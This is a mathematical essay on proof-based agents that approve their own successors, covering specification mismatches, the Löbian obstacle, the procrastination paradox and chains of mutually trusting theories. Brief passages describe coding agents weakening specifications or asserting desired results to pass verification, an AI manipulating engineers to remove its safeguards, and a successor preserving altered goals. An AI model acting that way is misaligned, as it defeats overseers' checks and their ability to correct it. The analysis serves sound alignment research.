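Amster and colleagues use a test set that includes 182 pairs in which an English requirement doesn't match its formal specification in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. In one pair, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the specification describes removing the last. All 182 pass the checker. The pairs were designed to pass, so the result shows that the checker can't detect such errors, but it doesn't show how common they are.

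*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often a specification fails to capture the intended task. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications, asked for programs with proofs, and read a small random sample of the successes by hand. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original task. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved its program correct against a specification that did not match the intended task. Some models wrote trivial programs when a weak specification allowed them.

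Another program might catch some of these mistakes. Amster and colleagues asked a language model whether each English requirement matched its formal specification, written in Dafny or one of three other languages. The average of its accuracy on matching pairs and its accuracy on mismatched pairs was between 80 and 84 per cent, depending on the language. This average rose to between 88 and 93 per cent when one model translated the specification into English without seeing the requirement and another compared the two English texts. All of these specifications were short enough to read at once, whereas a definition of utility for an agent acting in the physical world would be far longer. The method also relies on the judgement of a complicated program that nobody fully understands, and the verifier was supposed to make such reliance unnecessary.

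A specification may also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) distinguishes specifications that accept an incorrect program from those that reject a correct one. For a suggester-verifier agent with a tolerable fallback, the second error does much less harm, since the agent only loses an opportunity.

Builders who can't write down everything they care about might write down part of it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) recommends this for ordinary software, through targeted specifications where a misunderstanding is likely. The advice works well for prohibitions, since a rule against erasing files protects the files even if the builders forgot to protect anything else. It works less well for a utility function, because an agent that has to beat its fallback on an incomplete measure can do so by sacrificing whatever the measure omits.

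The risk grows when an agent writes the specification for its own work. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a proof is then useful only alongside evidence that the specification is right. The agent could restrict the program's inputs to an easy case, or add a rule that asserts the result it wants. A suggester can't do this to its own verifier, because the builders choose the theory and the target theorem. However, it can propose a successor with a different theory or target theorem. To judge that proposal, the parent's verifier needs a proof about how far the successor's proofs can be trusted.

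## Approving a successor of the same design, and the Löbian obstacle

The builders' argument for a suggester-verifier agent divides the agent's behaviour into two cases and, in one of them, assumes that T is sound. A parent that wants to install a successor of the same design would naturally use the same argument. Fallenstein and Soares formalize this argument inside the parent's own theory, where every assumption must be written as a formula.

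Suppose the parent observes o, and its suggester proposes an action a that installs a successor. For example, the agent with two registers might give its suggester a faster search routine and change nothing else, leaving both registers at 0. The successor has its own theory T′, suggester σ′ and fallback policy fb′. Once installed, it makes an observation o′ and takes the action sv′(o′). To install it, the parent needs a proof in T of the usual target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).

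### From the successor's fallback to the target theorem

The proof starts from what the rewrite is worth:

(1) EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, sv′(o′)).

Here P′(o′) is the probability that the successor observes o′, and EU′ is the expected utility of what it does next. The star means that the successor never gets a normal turn, perhaps because the power fails or someone overwrites its memory, and EU′(∗) is the value of that outcome. So the value of the rewrite is the average value of what the successor goes on to do.

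The parent also needs to compare the two fallback policies:

(2) P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, fb′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).

The left side is the value of the rewrite if the successor always took its fallback action, whether or not it actually would. This value must be at least what the parent would get by taking its own fallback now. Any disadvantage of rewriting, such as losing a turn, lowers the left side.

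The last requirement is a guarantee about the successor's behaviour:

(3) for every o′, EU′(o′, sv′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)).

If T proves all three lines, the target theorem follows by arithmetic. The sums in (1) and (2) use the same probabilities, and the successor guarantee (3) makes every term in (1) at least as large as its counterpart in (2). Therefore EU(o, a) is at least the left side of (2), which is at least EU(o, fb(o)).

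In the register example, suppose both fallback policies leave the registers at 0, which earns $0, and the power fails one time in ten, which also earns $0. The rewrite is then worth nine-tenths of what the successor earns. That is $18 if the successor writes 2 and 6, and a loss of $900 if it writes 3 and 5. The fallback comparison holds in both cases because both sides are $0, so only the successor guarantee rules out the loss.

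### The step that relies on an unseen proof

Write φ(o′, a′) for the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)), which is the successor's own target theorem. The parent can read the successor's verifier and see that it lets an action through only with a valid proof. So T proves the following:

for every o′, either T′ proves φ(o′, sv′(o′)), or sv′(o′) = fb′(o′).

The parent doesn't need to know anything about σ′ for this, or which case will occur. If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides of the guarantee are equal. If it acts on a proof, the parent knows only that T′ proves the action to be at least as good as the fallback, and still has to conclude that the action actually is at least as good.

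The parent can draw this conclusion if T contains a trust schema for T′. For every formula φ(n) about a number n, the schema supplies the axiom

for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

The sets of observations and actions are finite, so the parent can number the observation-action pairs. With ten observations and a hundred actions, the pair number n runs from 1 to 1,000, and a single axiom covers every action the successor might take. The successor guarantee follows, and so does the target theorem.

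*Löb's Theorem and Computer Programs* interprets such an axiom as a claim about a program. The program tests 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a number that encodes a proof of some statement X, and then halts. Trusting the theory about X means accepting, before anyone has run the program, that if it halts, X is true.

The trust schema is the only part of the derivation that requires the parent to believe the conclusion of a proof that it hasn't seen and that may not exist yet. The rest is about the environment or about code that the parent can inspect.

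### Giving the successor the same theory

The faster search routine doesn't change which proofs the verifier accepts, so T′ should be T. Logicians can build a theory that extends ZFC and contains the trust schema for itself. Its axioms have to mention the theory they belong to, which is possible using the diagonal lemma, a standard technique for self-reference. With such a theory, every step of the derivation above is valid, and the parent approves the rewrite.

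Unfortunately, the theory is inconsistent. With 0 = 1 as φ, the schema asserts T's own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T can prove only if it is inconsistent. T therefore proves every statement, including

for every o′ and a′, EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)).

In other words, every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. For the registers, writing 3 and 5, at a cost of $1,000, is at least as good as leaving them alone. T proves this, and the successor's verifier would accept the proof. The parent's proof that the rewrite is safe is formally correct but gives no assurance of safety, because the same theory also proves that every dangerous rewrite is safe.

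Restricting the schema to the thousand possible target theorems, the only statements whose proofs the agent needs to trust, would exclude 0 = 1 but would not remove the obstacle. Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately: if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. A theory that contained the schema for only those thousand statements would therefore prove all of them, including the one about writing 3 and 5.

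A stronger theory for the successor doesn't help either. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* illustrates this with a machine called Deep Thought 1.0, which is considering whether to build Deep Thought 2.0, a machine with greater powers of deduction. If the newer machine's theory proves everything that the older one's does, then a proof that the newer theory is reliable is also a proof that the older one is. Deep Thought 1.0 could give that proof about itself only if its theory were unreliable. (A weaker theory for the successor does escape the theorem, at the price of losing some strength with each rewrite.)

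### Why Löb's theorem holds

Löb's theorem is surprising enough that Norrish, in *Gödel II*, a set of lecture slides on logic, calls it "by far the weirdest result of the course". Its proof is short, though, and uses a sentence that refers to itself:

L: if T proves L, then φ.

The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence L for every φ. Strictly speaking, L is a statement about numbers, and T proves it equivalent to "if □L, then φ".

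The proof also uses three standard facts about provability. When T proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable in T, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □A → □□A for every statement A. T can also prove that whenever it proves both A and "if A, then B", it proves B.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Steps 1 to 5 take place inside T.

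1. Suppose that T proves L.
2. Then T also proves "T proves L", by the fact about checking proofs.
3. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Since T proves both this conditional and its condition, T proves φ.
4. By the assumption □φ → φ, it follows that φ is true.
5. So if T proves L, then φ. This is the sentence L itself, and T has now proved it without any supposition.
6. Because T has proved L, it can prove "T proves L".
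7. Step 5 gave "if T proves L, then φ", and step 6 gave its condition. T therefore proves φ.

Trust is used only at step 4. Without it, T proves only "if T proves L, then T proves φ", which is harmless. Once trust is assumed, the seven steps give a proof of φ for any choice of φ, including "writing 3 and 5 is at least as good as the fallback". Better axioms would not block the argument, because the same facts about provability are available in a stronger theory.

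A reader can easily lose track of the proof by confusing φ with □φ. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which presents the proof as a comic strip, says that mathematical logic taught its author to distinguish a statement from a proof of it, and from a proof that such a proof exists. Step 2 depends on the difference between □L and □□L, and step 4 on the difference between □φ and φ.

Norrish also gives a case in which Löb's theorem settles a real question, whether Leon Henkin's sentence H is true. Gödel's sentence amounts to "T does not prove this sentence", and if T is consistent, T doesn't prove it. H amounts to "T proves this sentence", so it is true if T proves it and false if T does not. T proves "if T proves H, then H", because H means that T proves H. By Löb's theorem, T proves H, so H is true. Löb's 1955 paper took its title from Henkin's problem.

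### With ordinary ZFC, the agent refuses

Suppose instead that both parent and successor use ZFC, without the added schema. Mathematicians generally take ZFC to be consistent, so the verifier no longer accepts everything. The parent can still prove the value of the rewrite (1) and the fallback comparison (2), and separate the two cases by reading the successor's code. The proof goes through in the case where the successor takes its fallback action. If the successor acts on a proof, the parent can show that ZFC proves the action is at least as good as the fallback, but it cannot conclude from this that the action is in fact at least as good. This gap, called the Löbian obstacle, leaves the parent without a proof of the target theorem, so its verifier blocks the rewrite and the parent takes its fallback action.

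If ZFC is consistent, no other derivation that treats the successor's suggester as unknown can succeed either. Suppose ZFC proved that the successor never does worse than its fallback, whatever its suggester proposes. ZFC also proves that writing 3 and 5 is worse than leaving the registers alone. Now suppose, still reasoning in ZFC, that ZFC were inconsistent. It would then contain a proof that writing 3 and 5 is at least as good as the fallback, some suggester would supply that proof, and the successor would write 3 and 5. This contradicts the guarantee, so ZFC would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

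The parent can approve a successor whose suggester it fully understands. For example, if σ′ proposes writing 2 and 6 on every observation, the parent can check that action directly. If the fallback is "carry on unchanged", the parent could also approve a faster routine that provably leads to the same actions, since the two options would tie. Neither exception covers a successor that might do something better than the parent can foresee, which is the usual reason for building one.

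The agent also refuses to approve an exact copy of itself, so it can't approve keeping its own code and trying again next turn. When the fallback is to leave the registers unchanged, the agent can't prove in general that its own next choice will be at least as good as the fallback.

The parent understands the short verifier, but ZFC gives it no reason to believe what the verifier accepts. This obstacle is separate from the general difficulty of analysing programs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, but the parent doesn't need one, because it only has to understand the verifier.

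### Checking one proof and trusting them all

An agent that uses ZFC can accept the conclusion of a particular proof. If the successor sent back a 500-line proof in favour of writing 2 and 6, the parent could check each line. The two share the same axioms and rules, so the proof would also be valid in the parent's theory. The parent would then accept its conclusion, φ, without needing the principle "if ZFC proves φ, then φ".

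It seems odd that the parent can accept every such proof on sight but can't say in advance that it will be right to do so. The reason is that two claims sound alike:

- for each statement φ that T proves, T ⊢ φ;
- T ⊢ "for each statement φ, if T proves φ, then φ".

The claim on the first line is trivially true because it only repeats itself. To prove the claim on the second line in general, T must also prove it for statements that T doesn't prove. For example, T must prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, which means proving that no such proof exists. Löb's theorem implies that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves, and the parent doesn't need the implication for those.

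Nonstandard models also illustrate this gap. If ZFC is consistent, then like PA it has models that contain a "proof" of 0 = 1 too long for anyone to write out. In such a model, a suggester could supply a "proof" in favour of writing 3 and 5. The axioms of ZFC hold in that model too, so ZFC can't prove that this never happens. A parent that knows only that a proof exists can't rule out a "proof" of this kind, whereas a parent with 500 actual lines in front of it can, because those lines form an ordinary finite text.

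Real programs can search only through proofs of limited length, but this does not by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for such searches too. According to *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, the phenomena that researchers study with the original theorem persist when the limits are large enough.

A reader in the same discussion suggested that the older agent, even if it can't prove its successor reliable, could perhaps prove "if my own decisions are reliable, then so are my successor's", and act on that. To do so, it has to assume that its own decisions are reliable. If it assumes only that the original theory T is consistent, it in effect acts on proofs in a larger theory, T plus "T is consistent". A successor of the same design also acts on proofs in the larger theory, which can't prove its own consistency. If the agent instead assumes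 the consistency of everything it relies on, including this assumption, its theory proves its own consistency in one line and is therefore inconsistent.

### Three demands that produce the obstacle together

The obstacle appears only when the builders impose three requirements at once. The parent must be able to approve a successor without foreseeing its actions. The successor must be similar to the parent, so that it acts on proofs in a theory at least as strong as the parent's. The parent must also judge building a successor by the same rule as any other action, which requires the parent to prove the target theorem in T. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the obstacle.

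If the parent can foresee the successor's actions, it can check them one by one. It could also consider only successors that are easy to analyse. People who verify software often do something similar, grouping a program's possible states into a manageable number of classes and checking every transition between them. This can work very well for one rewrite, since the parent can choose a successor that suits the method. It is less promising for a long series of rewrites. The millionth successor may rest on design principles that the first agent doesn't know, and its code doesn't exist yet for the first agent to examine. The first agent has to argue that each generation will reason correctly about the next, and an argument of that form needs the trust schema.

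If the successor may differ from the parent, the parent could build a simple machine that doesn't act on proofs, such as a thermostat, and prove directly what that machine will do. It could also build an agent with a weaker theory. Neither choice suits an agent that is meant to keep improving, although the loss of strength in the theory might be tolerable if the agent planned only a few rewrites.

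The demand for a single rule looks like the easiest to give up, since the builders could write two. For an outside action, such as writing to the registers, the agent would still need a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the fallback. For a rewrite, it would need to prove only the value of the rewrite, the fallback comparison, and that the successor's verifier accepts the same proofs in T and follows the same two rules. The trust schema would not appear anywhere. If T is sound, the builders can argue from outside T that every generation is safe, much as they did for the first.

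This split rule allows the harmless rewrite, and it might be good enough for a program that changes only its own code on one computer. But somebody has to define which actions count as rewrites. Suppose the register agent considers connecting an outside machine that searches for proofs in T and writes any pair of numbers with a proof in its favour. If the builders' definition classes this machine as a successor, the agent may connect it. If the definition classes it as equipment, the agent needs a proof that its effects will be good and faces the Löbian obstacle again, even though the machine does the same thing in both cases.

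The definition also has to cover what the agent might become. Fallenstein and Soares wanted agents that could spread themselves over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. A rule that depends on identifying a familiar kind of verifier may not apply to such a system. An agent can also change what it will be allowed to do without modifying its code itself. For example, talking to an engineer is an outside action by any ordinary definition, but it may lead the engineer to rewrite the agent. Demski and colleagues want assurance that an AI system won't be motivated to remove its safeguards, and they count manipulating people as one way to remove them, alongside direct self-modification.

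A subtler proposal keeps one rule for all actions but separates what the agent believes from what it acts on. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes a "box-ignoring" system. If the agent can prove φ preceded by any number of boxes (□φ, □□φ, and so on), it acts as though it had proved φ. It doesn't add φ to its beliefs, because a rule for inferring φ from □φ in its reasoning would make it inconsistent. This lets the agent use a notebook of its past results. When it reads φ there, it can conclude only that it once proved φ, but it can still act as though it had proved φ now.

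Even with this looser rule, the agent still can't trust a copy of itself, so the original obstacle remains. When the agent sees its copy do something, it can prove that the copy found a proof of safety behind some number of boxes, but not which number, because the copy's behaviour doesn't reveal it. The agent's rule requires a statement with a definite number of boxes.

Some readers of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* asked why people should solve the problem when a capable AI could solve it itself. One reply was that an AI of roughly human ability might get past the obstacle with a crude fix that altered its successor's goals. The successor might then be clever enough to find a proper solution, and would use it to preserve the altered goals.

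## The procrastination paradox: how self-trust lets an agent put off its goal forever

A theory that contains the trust schema for itself proves every statement, so an agent that uses it may do anything its suggester proposes. The argument for this relied on a contrived-looking sentence about its own provability, but Fallenstein and Soares give an ordinary task in which the problem also appears.

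An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. It acts in an endless series of steps, and at each one it can either press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

### The case for waiting

The agent considers doing nothing. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that it can wait again and still reach its goal. It concludes that it will reach the goal either way, so it may do nothing now.

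A single delay is harmless if the agent presses the button at the next step. But this argument for waiting doesn't depend on which step it is, so the agent can repeat it at every later step. It then always waits, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who is always planning to do some piece of work "later".

The argument assumes only one thing about the agent's future reasoning, which is that any argument the agent later finds for waiting will be right. That later argument need not be a formal proof, so Fallenstein and Soares suspect that the problem extends beyond agents that use proofs. Formal versions of the same reasoning had already exposed faults in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky (2013) gave one version in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a MIRI workshop note about chains of different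 theories in which each trusts the next. The other applies to the probabilistic system of Christiano and his colleagues.

### The proof that waiting is as good as pressing

The button problem fits easily into the suggester-verifier design. There is only one possible observation, so we can leave it out of the notation and write sv for the agent's actual choice. The values are

EU(press) = 1,

EU(wait) = EU(sv),

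and the fallback is to press. Pressing achieves the goal, so it has the highest possible value. Waiting leaves the same choice to the next agent, which runs the same code, so waiting is worth whatever that agent's choice is worth. If the suggester proposes waiting, it has to prove the target theorem

EU(wait) ≥ 1.

With pressing as the fallback, the agent can fail to press only if the verifier accepts a proof that waiting is just as good.

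A theory T with the trust schema for itself supplies such a proof:

1. The next agent either presses or waits. If it presses, then sv is "press", so EU(wait) = EU(press) = 1.
2. If the next agent waits, it is not taking its fallback action, so its verifier must have accepted a valid proof in T that EU(wait) ≥ 1.
3. By the trust schema, whatever T proves is true, so EU(wait) ≥ 1 in this case too.
4. In both cases EU(wait) ≥ 1, which is the target theorem.

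This is the simplest case of the argument a parent uses to approve a successor of the same design. The successor is an exact copy, the power never fails, and the two fallback policies have the same value.

If the suggester offers this proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent waits. Fallenstein and Soares define the suggester as a deterministic program, so it offers the same proof whenever it gets the same observation. Every later agent therefore waits too.

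Once sv is "wait", the equation EU(wait) = EU(sv) becomes

EU(wait) = EU(wait).

Every number satisfies this equation, so it doesn't determine what waiting is worth. The value of waiting at step 1 is the value of the choice at step 2, which is the value of the choice at step 3, and so on without end. The true value depends on whether anyone ever presses the button. Nobody does, so waiting is worth 0, and the target theorem that the verifier accepted amounts to 0 ≥ 1.

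We already knew that T was inconsistent, but the proof above takes only four steps and doesn't need the diagonal lemma. It uses the trust schema for a single statement, EU(wait) ≥ 1. The self-reference comes from the situation, because the value of waiting depends on the agent's code, and the code acts on proofs about the value of waiting. The same self-reference arises whenever an agent leaves a decision to a copy of itself.

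### The same agent without the trust schema

If the agent uses ordinary ZFC, the Löbian obstacle blocks step 3. The suggester has no valid proof to offer by this route, so the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. The agent does its job here because of the same refusal to trust a copy that blocks harmless rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

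They don't check whether some other proof in ZFC could justify waiting, but a short argument rules this out. Suppose the suggester returned a valid proof that EU(wait) ≥ 1. The agent would then wait at every step. ZFC can prove this, because running the agent's code on its one observation is a finite calculation. It follows in ZFC that nobody ever presses the button, so EU(wait) = 0. Together with the suggester's proof, this gives 0 ≥ 1. So if ZFC is consistent, no suggester can produce such a proof, and the agent presses at the first step.

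A simplified version of the agent, which is not in their paper, shows how close the button problem is to Gödel's work. Let φ be the statement "some later agent will press the button". The simplified agent has no suggester. It waits if T proves φ, and otherwise it presses. (No program could finish searching through infinitely many proofs, so this agent is an idealisation.) All the agents run the same code in the same situation, so they all do the same thing. A later agent therefore presses exactly if T does not prove φ. In symbols,

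φ ↔ ¬□φ,

where the double arrow means "exactly if" and □ refers to T. Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "T does not prove this sentence", has the same form. T can prove the equivalence by reasoning about the agent's code.

If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because the proof can be checked in T. But φ and the equivalence imply ¬□φ, so T proves that too and is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves φ, and the agent presses. If the steps continue after the press, the next agent presses too, so φ is true even though T can't prove it.

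So waiting once would have been safe. The agent can't take advantage of this, because any proof that justified waiting now would also be available to every later agent. They would all wait, and φ would be false.

Now give T the trust schema, which includes the axiom □φ → φ. Reasoning inside T, suppose □φ. Then φ is true by the axiom, so □φ is false by the equivalence. T therefore proves ¬□φ and, by the equivalence again, φ. The agent finds this proof and waits, as do all its successors. Adding this one axiom turns an agent that presses immediately into one that never presses.

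T also proves that φ is equivalent to T's consistency. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including φ, so all the agents wait and φ is false. Conversely, if φ is false, then T proves φ, which we have just seen makes T inconsistent. So an agent that could prove that a later copy of itself would press could also prove that its own theory is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if the theory is consistent.

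A real agent would have to stop searching at some point, for example after checking every proof of up to a million symbols. If T is consistent, this agent still presses, because its search fails. If the search found a proof of φ, T could also prove that the search succeeds, and therefore that all the agents wait, which contradicts φ. Because the search fails, T can prove φ with a proof that writes out the whole failed search and concludes that the next agent will press. This proof must have more than a million symbols, or the search would have found it.

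### A sender that stops once it knows

Computer scientists met a similar problem before the work at MIRI, when designing programs that act on what they know. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018; preliminary version 1998) describes a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement.

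Suppose now that every message arrives, after exactly five rounds. The sender with the original rule sends the bit ten times, because the acknowledgement takes five rounds to come back. A sender that stops as soon as it knows that the bit has arrived sends it five times. Sending it once would be enough, so it seems sensible to stop even earlier, with the rule

if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise, send it.

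No program can follow this rule. If the sender is going to send the bit in some round, it knows this because it knows its own program. It therefore knows that the bit will arrive, so under the rule, it should not send the bit. If the sender never sends the bit, the bit never arrives, so under the rule, it should send it. The rule therefore requires the sender to send the bit if and only if it never does. The mistake is easy to miss, and Halpern and Moses took several months to notice it after using the rule in a draft of a 1995 book with two colleagues.

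The idealised button agent has almost the same rule, with "T proves" in place of "you know", but it can follow the rule and press. The sender counts as knowing everything that is true in all possible runs of its program, so if it is going to act, it knows that it will. The button agent can be about to press without T proving that it will, because a true statement may have no proof in T.

In standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, which is the trust schema with "knows" in place of "proves". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics, and some standard logics of belief, become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to the agent's own knowledge or belief. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. This conclusion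 may be too strong for models that never allow such sentences. Halpern and Moses's logic is consistent, and the circularity appears there only as a rule that nobody can carry out.

In Halpern and Moses's repaired rule, the sender should stop if it believes that the bit would arrive even if it did not send now. With an ordinary "if", the statement "if I don't send now, the bit will arrive" is true whenever the sender does send, because its condition is false. Halpern and Moses instead consider the case where the sender does not send but events are otherwise as close as possible to the real ones, and ask whether the bit arrives.

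They prove that a sender can follow the new rule by sending the bit once, in any round fixed in advance. Suppose it plans to send in round 1,000. In any other round, it can do nothing, as planned, and the bit still arrives. If it did nothing in round 1,000, the bit would never arrive, so the rule requires the sender to send it then. A plan never to send breaks the rule, because the bit would never arrive and the rule would require the sender to send it.

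This is close to the behavior we want from the button agent, which should be able to put off pressing until step 1,000 but not forever. But a sender of this kind has to count the rounds and know its own plan, whereas the original button agent has no clock and faces the same situation at every step. The repair also doesn't help a parent whose successor reasons better than it does, because the parent can't know what plan the successor will follow.

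### Whether the argument lacks a base case

Many people's first reaction to the argument for waiting is that it is a recursion with no base case. Waiting is fine because the next agent's choice is fine, that choice is fine because of the one after it, and so on forever. A proof by induction on the natural numbers needs a starting case. Here the starting case would have to be the last agent, and an endless chain has no last agent.

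Programmers deal with the same gap when they check recursive programs. Suppose a program f, given a number n, calls itself on n + 1 and returns the result. To show that f returns only 1, we can assume that the inner call returns only 1. This correctly proves that if f returns a number, it is 1, but f never returns anything. To show that a recursive program finishes, programmers have to find a quantity that shrinks with every call and can't shrink forever.

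The case for waiting establishes a similar "if" statement: if any agent ever stops waiting, it presses the button. This is true, but it doesn't establish that any agent ever stops, so the objection correctly explains why the conclusion is false.

However, asking for a base case doesn't identify an invalid step in the formal proof. The proof has four steps, and each follows from the axioms of T by ordinary logic. It doesn't run through an infinite series of agents, because the trust schema covers all their proofs at once. If every step is valid and the conclusion is false, one of the premises must be false. The descriptions of the button and the agent's code are correct by stipulation, so the false premise must be the trust schema. A base case would weaken that schema by allowing trust only when something guarantees that the chain of trust will end.

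This guarantee is easy to provide for the button. Every agent carries a counter, passes on a smaller number if it waits, and presses when the counter reaches 0. If the counter starts at 7, the agents can put off pressing at most seven times. T can prove by induction, without any trust schema, that some agent will press.

The remedy is less attractive for trust in general, because a counter that limits how many times an agent may rely on a successor's proofs also limits how many times the agent can improve itself by rewriting. Weakening the theory at each rewrite has the same drawback. An agent meant to keep improving indefinitely needs a form of trust without such a limit, and the paradox shows that the most obvious candidate doesn't work.

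### Finite time

There may also be a last step in the real world, since no agent will get infinitely many chances to press a button. If the agent knows which step is the last, the informal argument fails at that step because the agent can't rely on a next one. It then presses the button, and the delay doesn't matter because the agent doesn't care when the button is pressed.

This reply rescues the informal argument, but it doesn't protect an agent that uses the trust schema. At the last step waiting is worth 0, so the target theorem for waiting is 0 ≥ 1. A theory with the trust schema for itself is inconsistent no matter how many steps the world has, so it proves this statement along with every other. If the suggester offers the proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent misses its last chance.

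Waiting in the real world also usually carries some risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that the power fails for good. Then

EU(wait) = 0.99 × EU(sv),

which is at most 0.99. Pressing is worth 1, so a sound theory can't prove that waiting is as good, and the proof above fails at its first step. A goal that gave more credit for an earlier press would have a similar effect. Discounting of this kind plays a part in some of the proposed repairs, but it has to work together with a consistent theory, because an inconsistent one would prove that waiting was better however large the risk.

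The endless case is also worth studying even if it never occurs. A person can easily see that an agent that makes the same choice at every step must either press now or never press. The formal agent with the trust schema fails to draw this conclusion from a complete and correct description of its situation. A formal model of reasoning about successors should at least get a case this simple right if researchers want to rely on it.

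### Problems in which every delay pays

In many decision theory puzzles, an infinite horizon leads to absurd behaviour, so it might seem to be the cause of this paradox too. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) uses the name "procrastination paradoxes" for a family of such puzzles, in which the reward grows for as long as the agent delays.

In one of them, an agent starts with $2 and may quit at any time and keep its winnings. If it continues, it flips a fair coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by a fixed number greater than 2. Tails ends the game, wipes out the winnings, and costs the agent a dollar for each flip it has made.

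Suppose the multiplier is 3. Quitting at once is worth $2. Flipping once and then quitting is worth ½ × $6 − ½ × $1, or $2.50 on average, and planning to stop after two heads is worth $3.50. Planning to stop after ten heads is worth about $113, and a longer plan is always worth more. But an agent that never quits is certain to flip tails eventually and lose everything, with an average loss of $2. Casper points out that a naive calculation gives never quitting an infinite expected value, because it counts winnings that the agent never collects.

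This game has no best plan, because any plan that stops could earn more by stopping later. We can hardly blame an agent for failing to choose one. In the button problem, by contrast, pressing at the first step earns 1, the highest possible value. The agent goes wrong even though it has an ideal option and gains nothing by waiting. Its error also comes from a false proof about its own successor, whereas Casper's agent could misjudge the coin game without building or trusting another agent.

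### What the paradox refutes

The paradox is closer to a proof by contradiction than to a prediction that advanced agents will put things off. If an agent may rely on whatever its successors prove in its own theory, it may leave pressing the button to them forever, even though it requires every action to be at least as good as pressing it. So designers should not let an agent rely on its successors' proofs in this way. The argument does not show that anyone has built such an agent, or that a capable agent would reason like this.

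Even in the formal model, the agent waits only if the suggester proposes waiting. The trust schema means that the verifier will accept that proposal. The agent would still press at the first step if the suggester always proposed pressing or returned only errors. But the verifier no longer protects the agent against a bad suggester.

Researchers sometimes predict that rational agents will delay for other reasons. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, by Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, studies games in which several agents must together perform a burdensome action a certain number of times before a deadline. Each agent wants the task completed but would rather leave the work to the others. The paper finds that an agent that can't see into the others tends to put off its share, which makes sense given the burden of acting and what the others might do. The button agent, by contrast,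 loses nothing by pressing and can leave the work only to its future self.

The paradox shows that an agent cannot always infer "this action achieves my goal" from "I have proved that this action achieves my goal", though the inference seems hard to avoid. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Tiling Agents* makes this point and asks whether the inference can be trusted for some class of statements. In the button example, it fails for a claim that something will happen at some unspecified later time, and no amount of waiting can show such a claim to be false.

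## Why an endless chain of mutually trusting theories proves falsehoods

Every agent in the button story used the same theory, and the problem arose because that theory trusted itself. One response is to have each theory trust only a different one. The first agent reasons in a theory T(0) and builds a successor that reasons in another theory, T(1). T(0) trusts T(1), meaning that T(0) contains the trust schema for T(1). The successor may build a successor of its own, so T(1) has to trust some T(2), and so on.

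The list can't circle back to its beginning. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that if T(0) proves T(1) consistent, T(1) proves T(2) consistent and T(2) proves T(0) consistent, then T(0) can combine the three proofs to prove its own consistency. So T(0) is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A list that stops at T(7) avoids this but allows only seven rewrites. The remaining option is a list that never ends, in which each theory trusts the next and none trusts itself.

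### The plain chain is inconsistent

In the simplest version, T(n) consists of PA together with the following axiom for every formula φ:

for every x, if T(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Stiennon, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition, even though T(0) refers to T(1), which refers to T(2), and so on without end. The axioms of T(0) mention those of T(1) without containing them, so a program that can refer to its own text can print the axioms of any T(n).

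Each theory in the chain proves everything that the next one does. For example, T(0) can verify any proof in T(1) and, because it trusts T(1), accept the conclusion. T(0) also proves that T(1) is consistent, which T(1) can't prove if it is consistent. Each rewrite would therefore leave an agent with a slightly weaker theory, but the agent would never run out of theories. It would move to a weaker theory because an agent using T(0) can approve a successor that uses T(1), but not one that uses T(0).

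The plain chain is inconsistent. All its theories follow the same recipe, so whatever T(0) can prove about T(1) from that recipe, T(1) can prove about T(2), and so on down the chain. Let C be the statement "at least one theory in the chain is consistent".

1. T(n) trusts T(n+1), so it proves that T(n+1) is consistent, and therefore proves C. The same proof works at every place in the chain, and PA can verify that it does.
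2. Now add C to PA as an axiom and reason in this larger theory. By C, some T(n) is consistent. This T(n) contains PA and proves C, so PA + C must be consistent too, because T(n) would inherit any contradiction in it.
3. PA + C has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that PA refutes C.
4. Every T(n) contains PA, so it refutes C as well. But by step 1 it also proves C.

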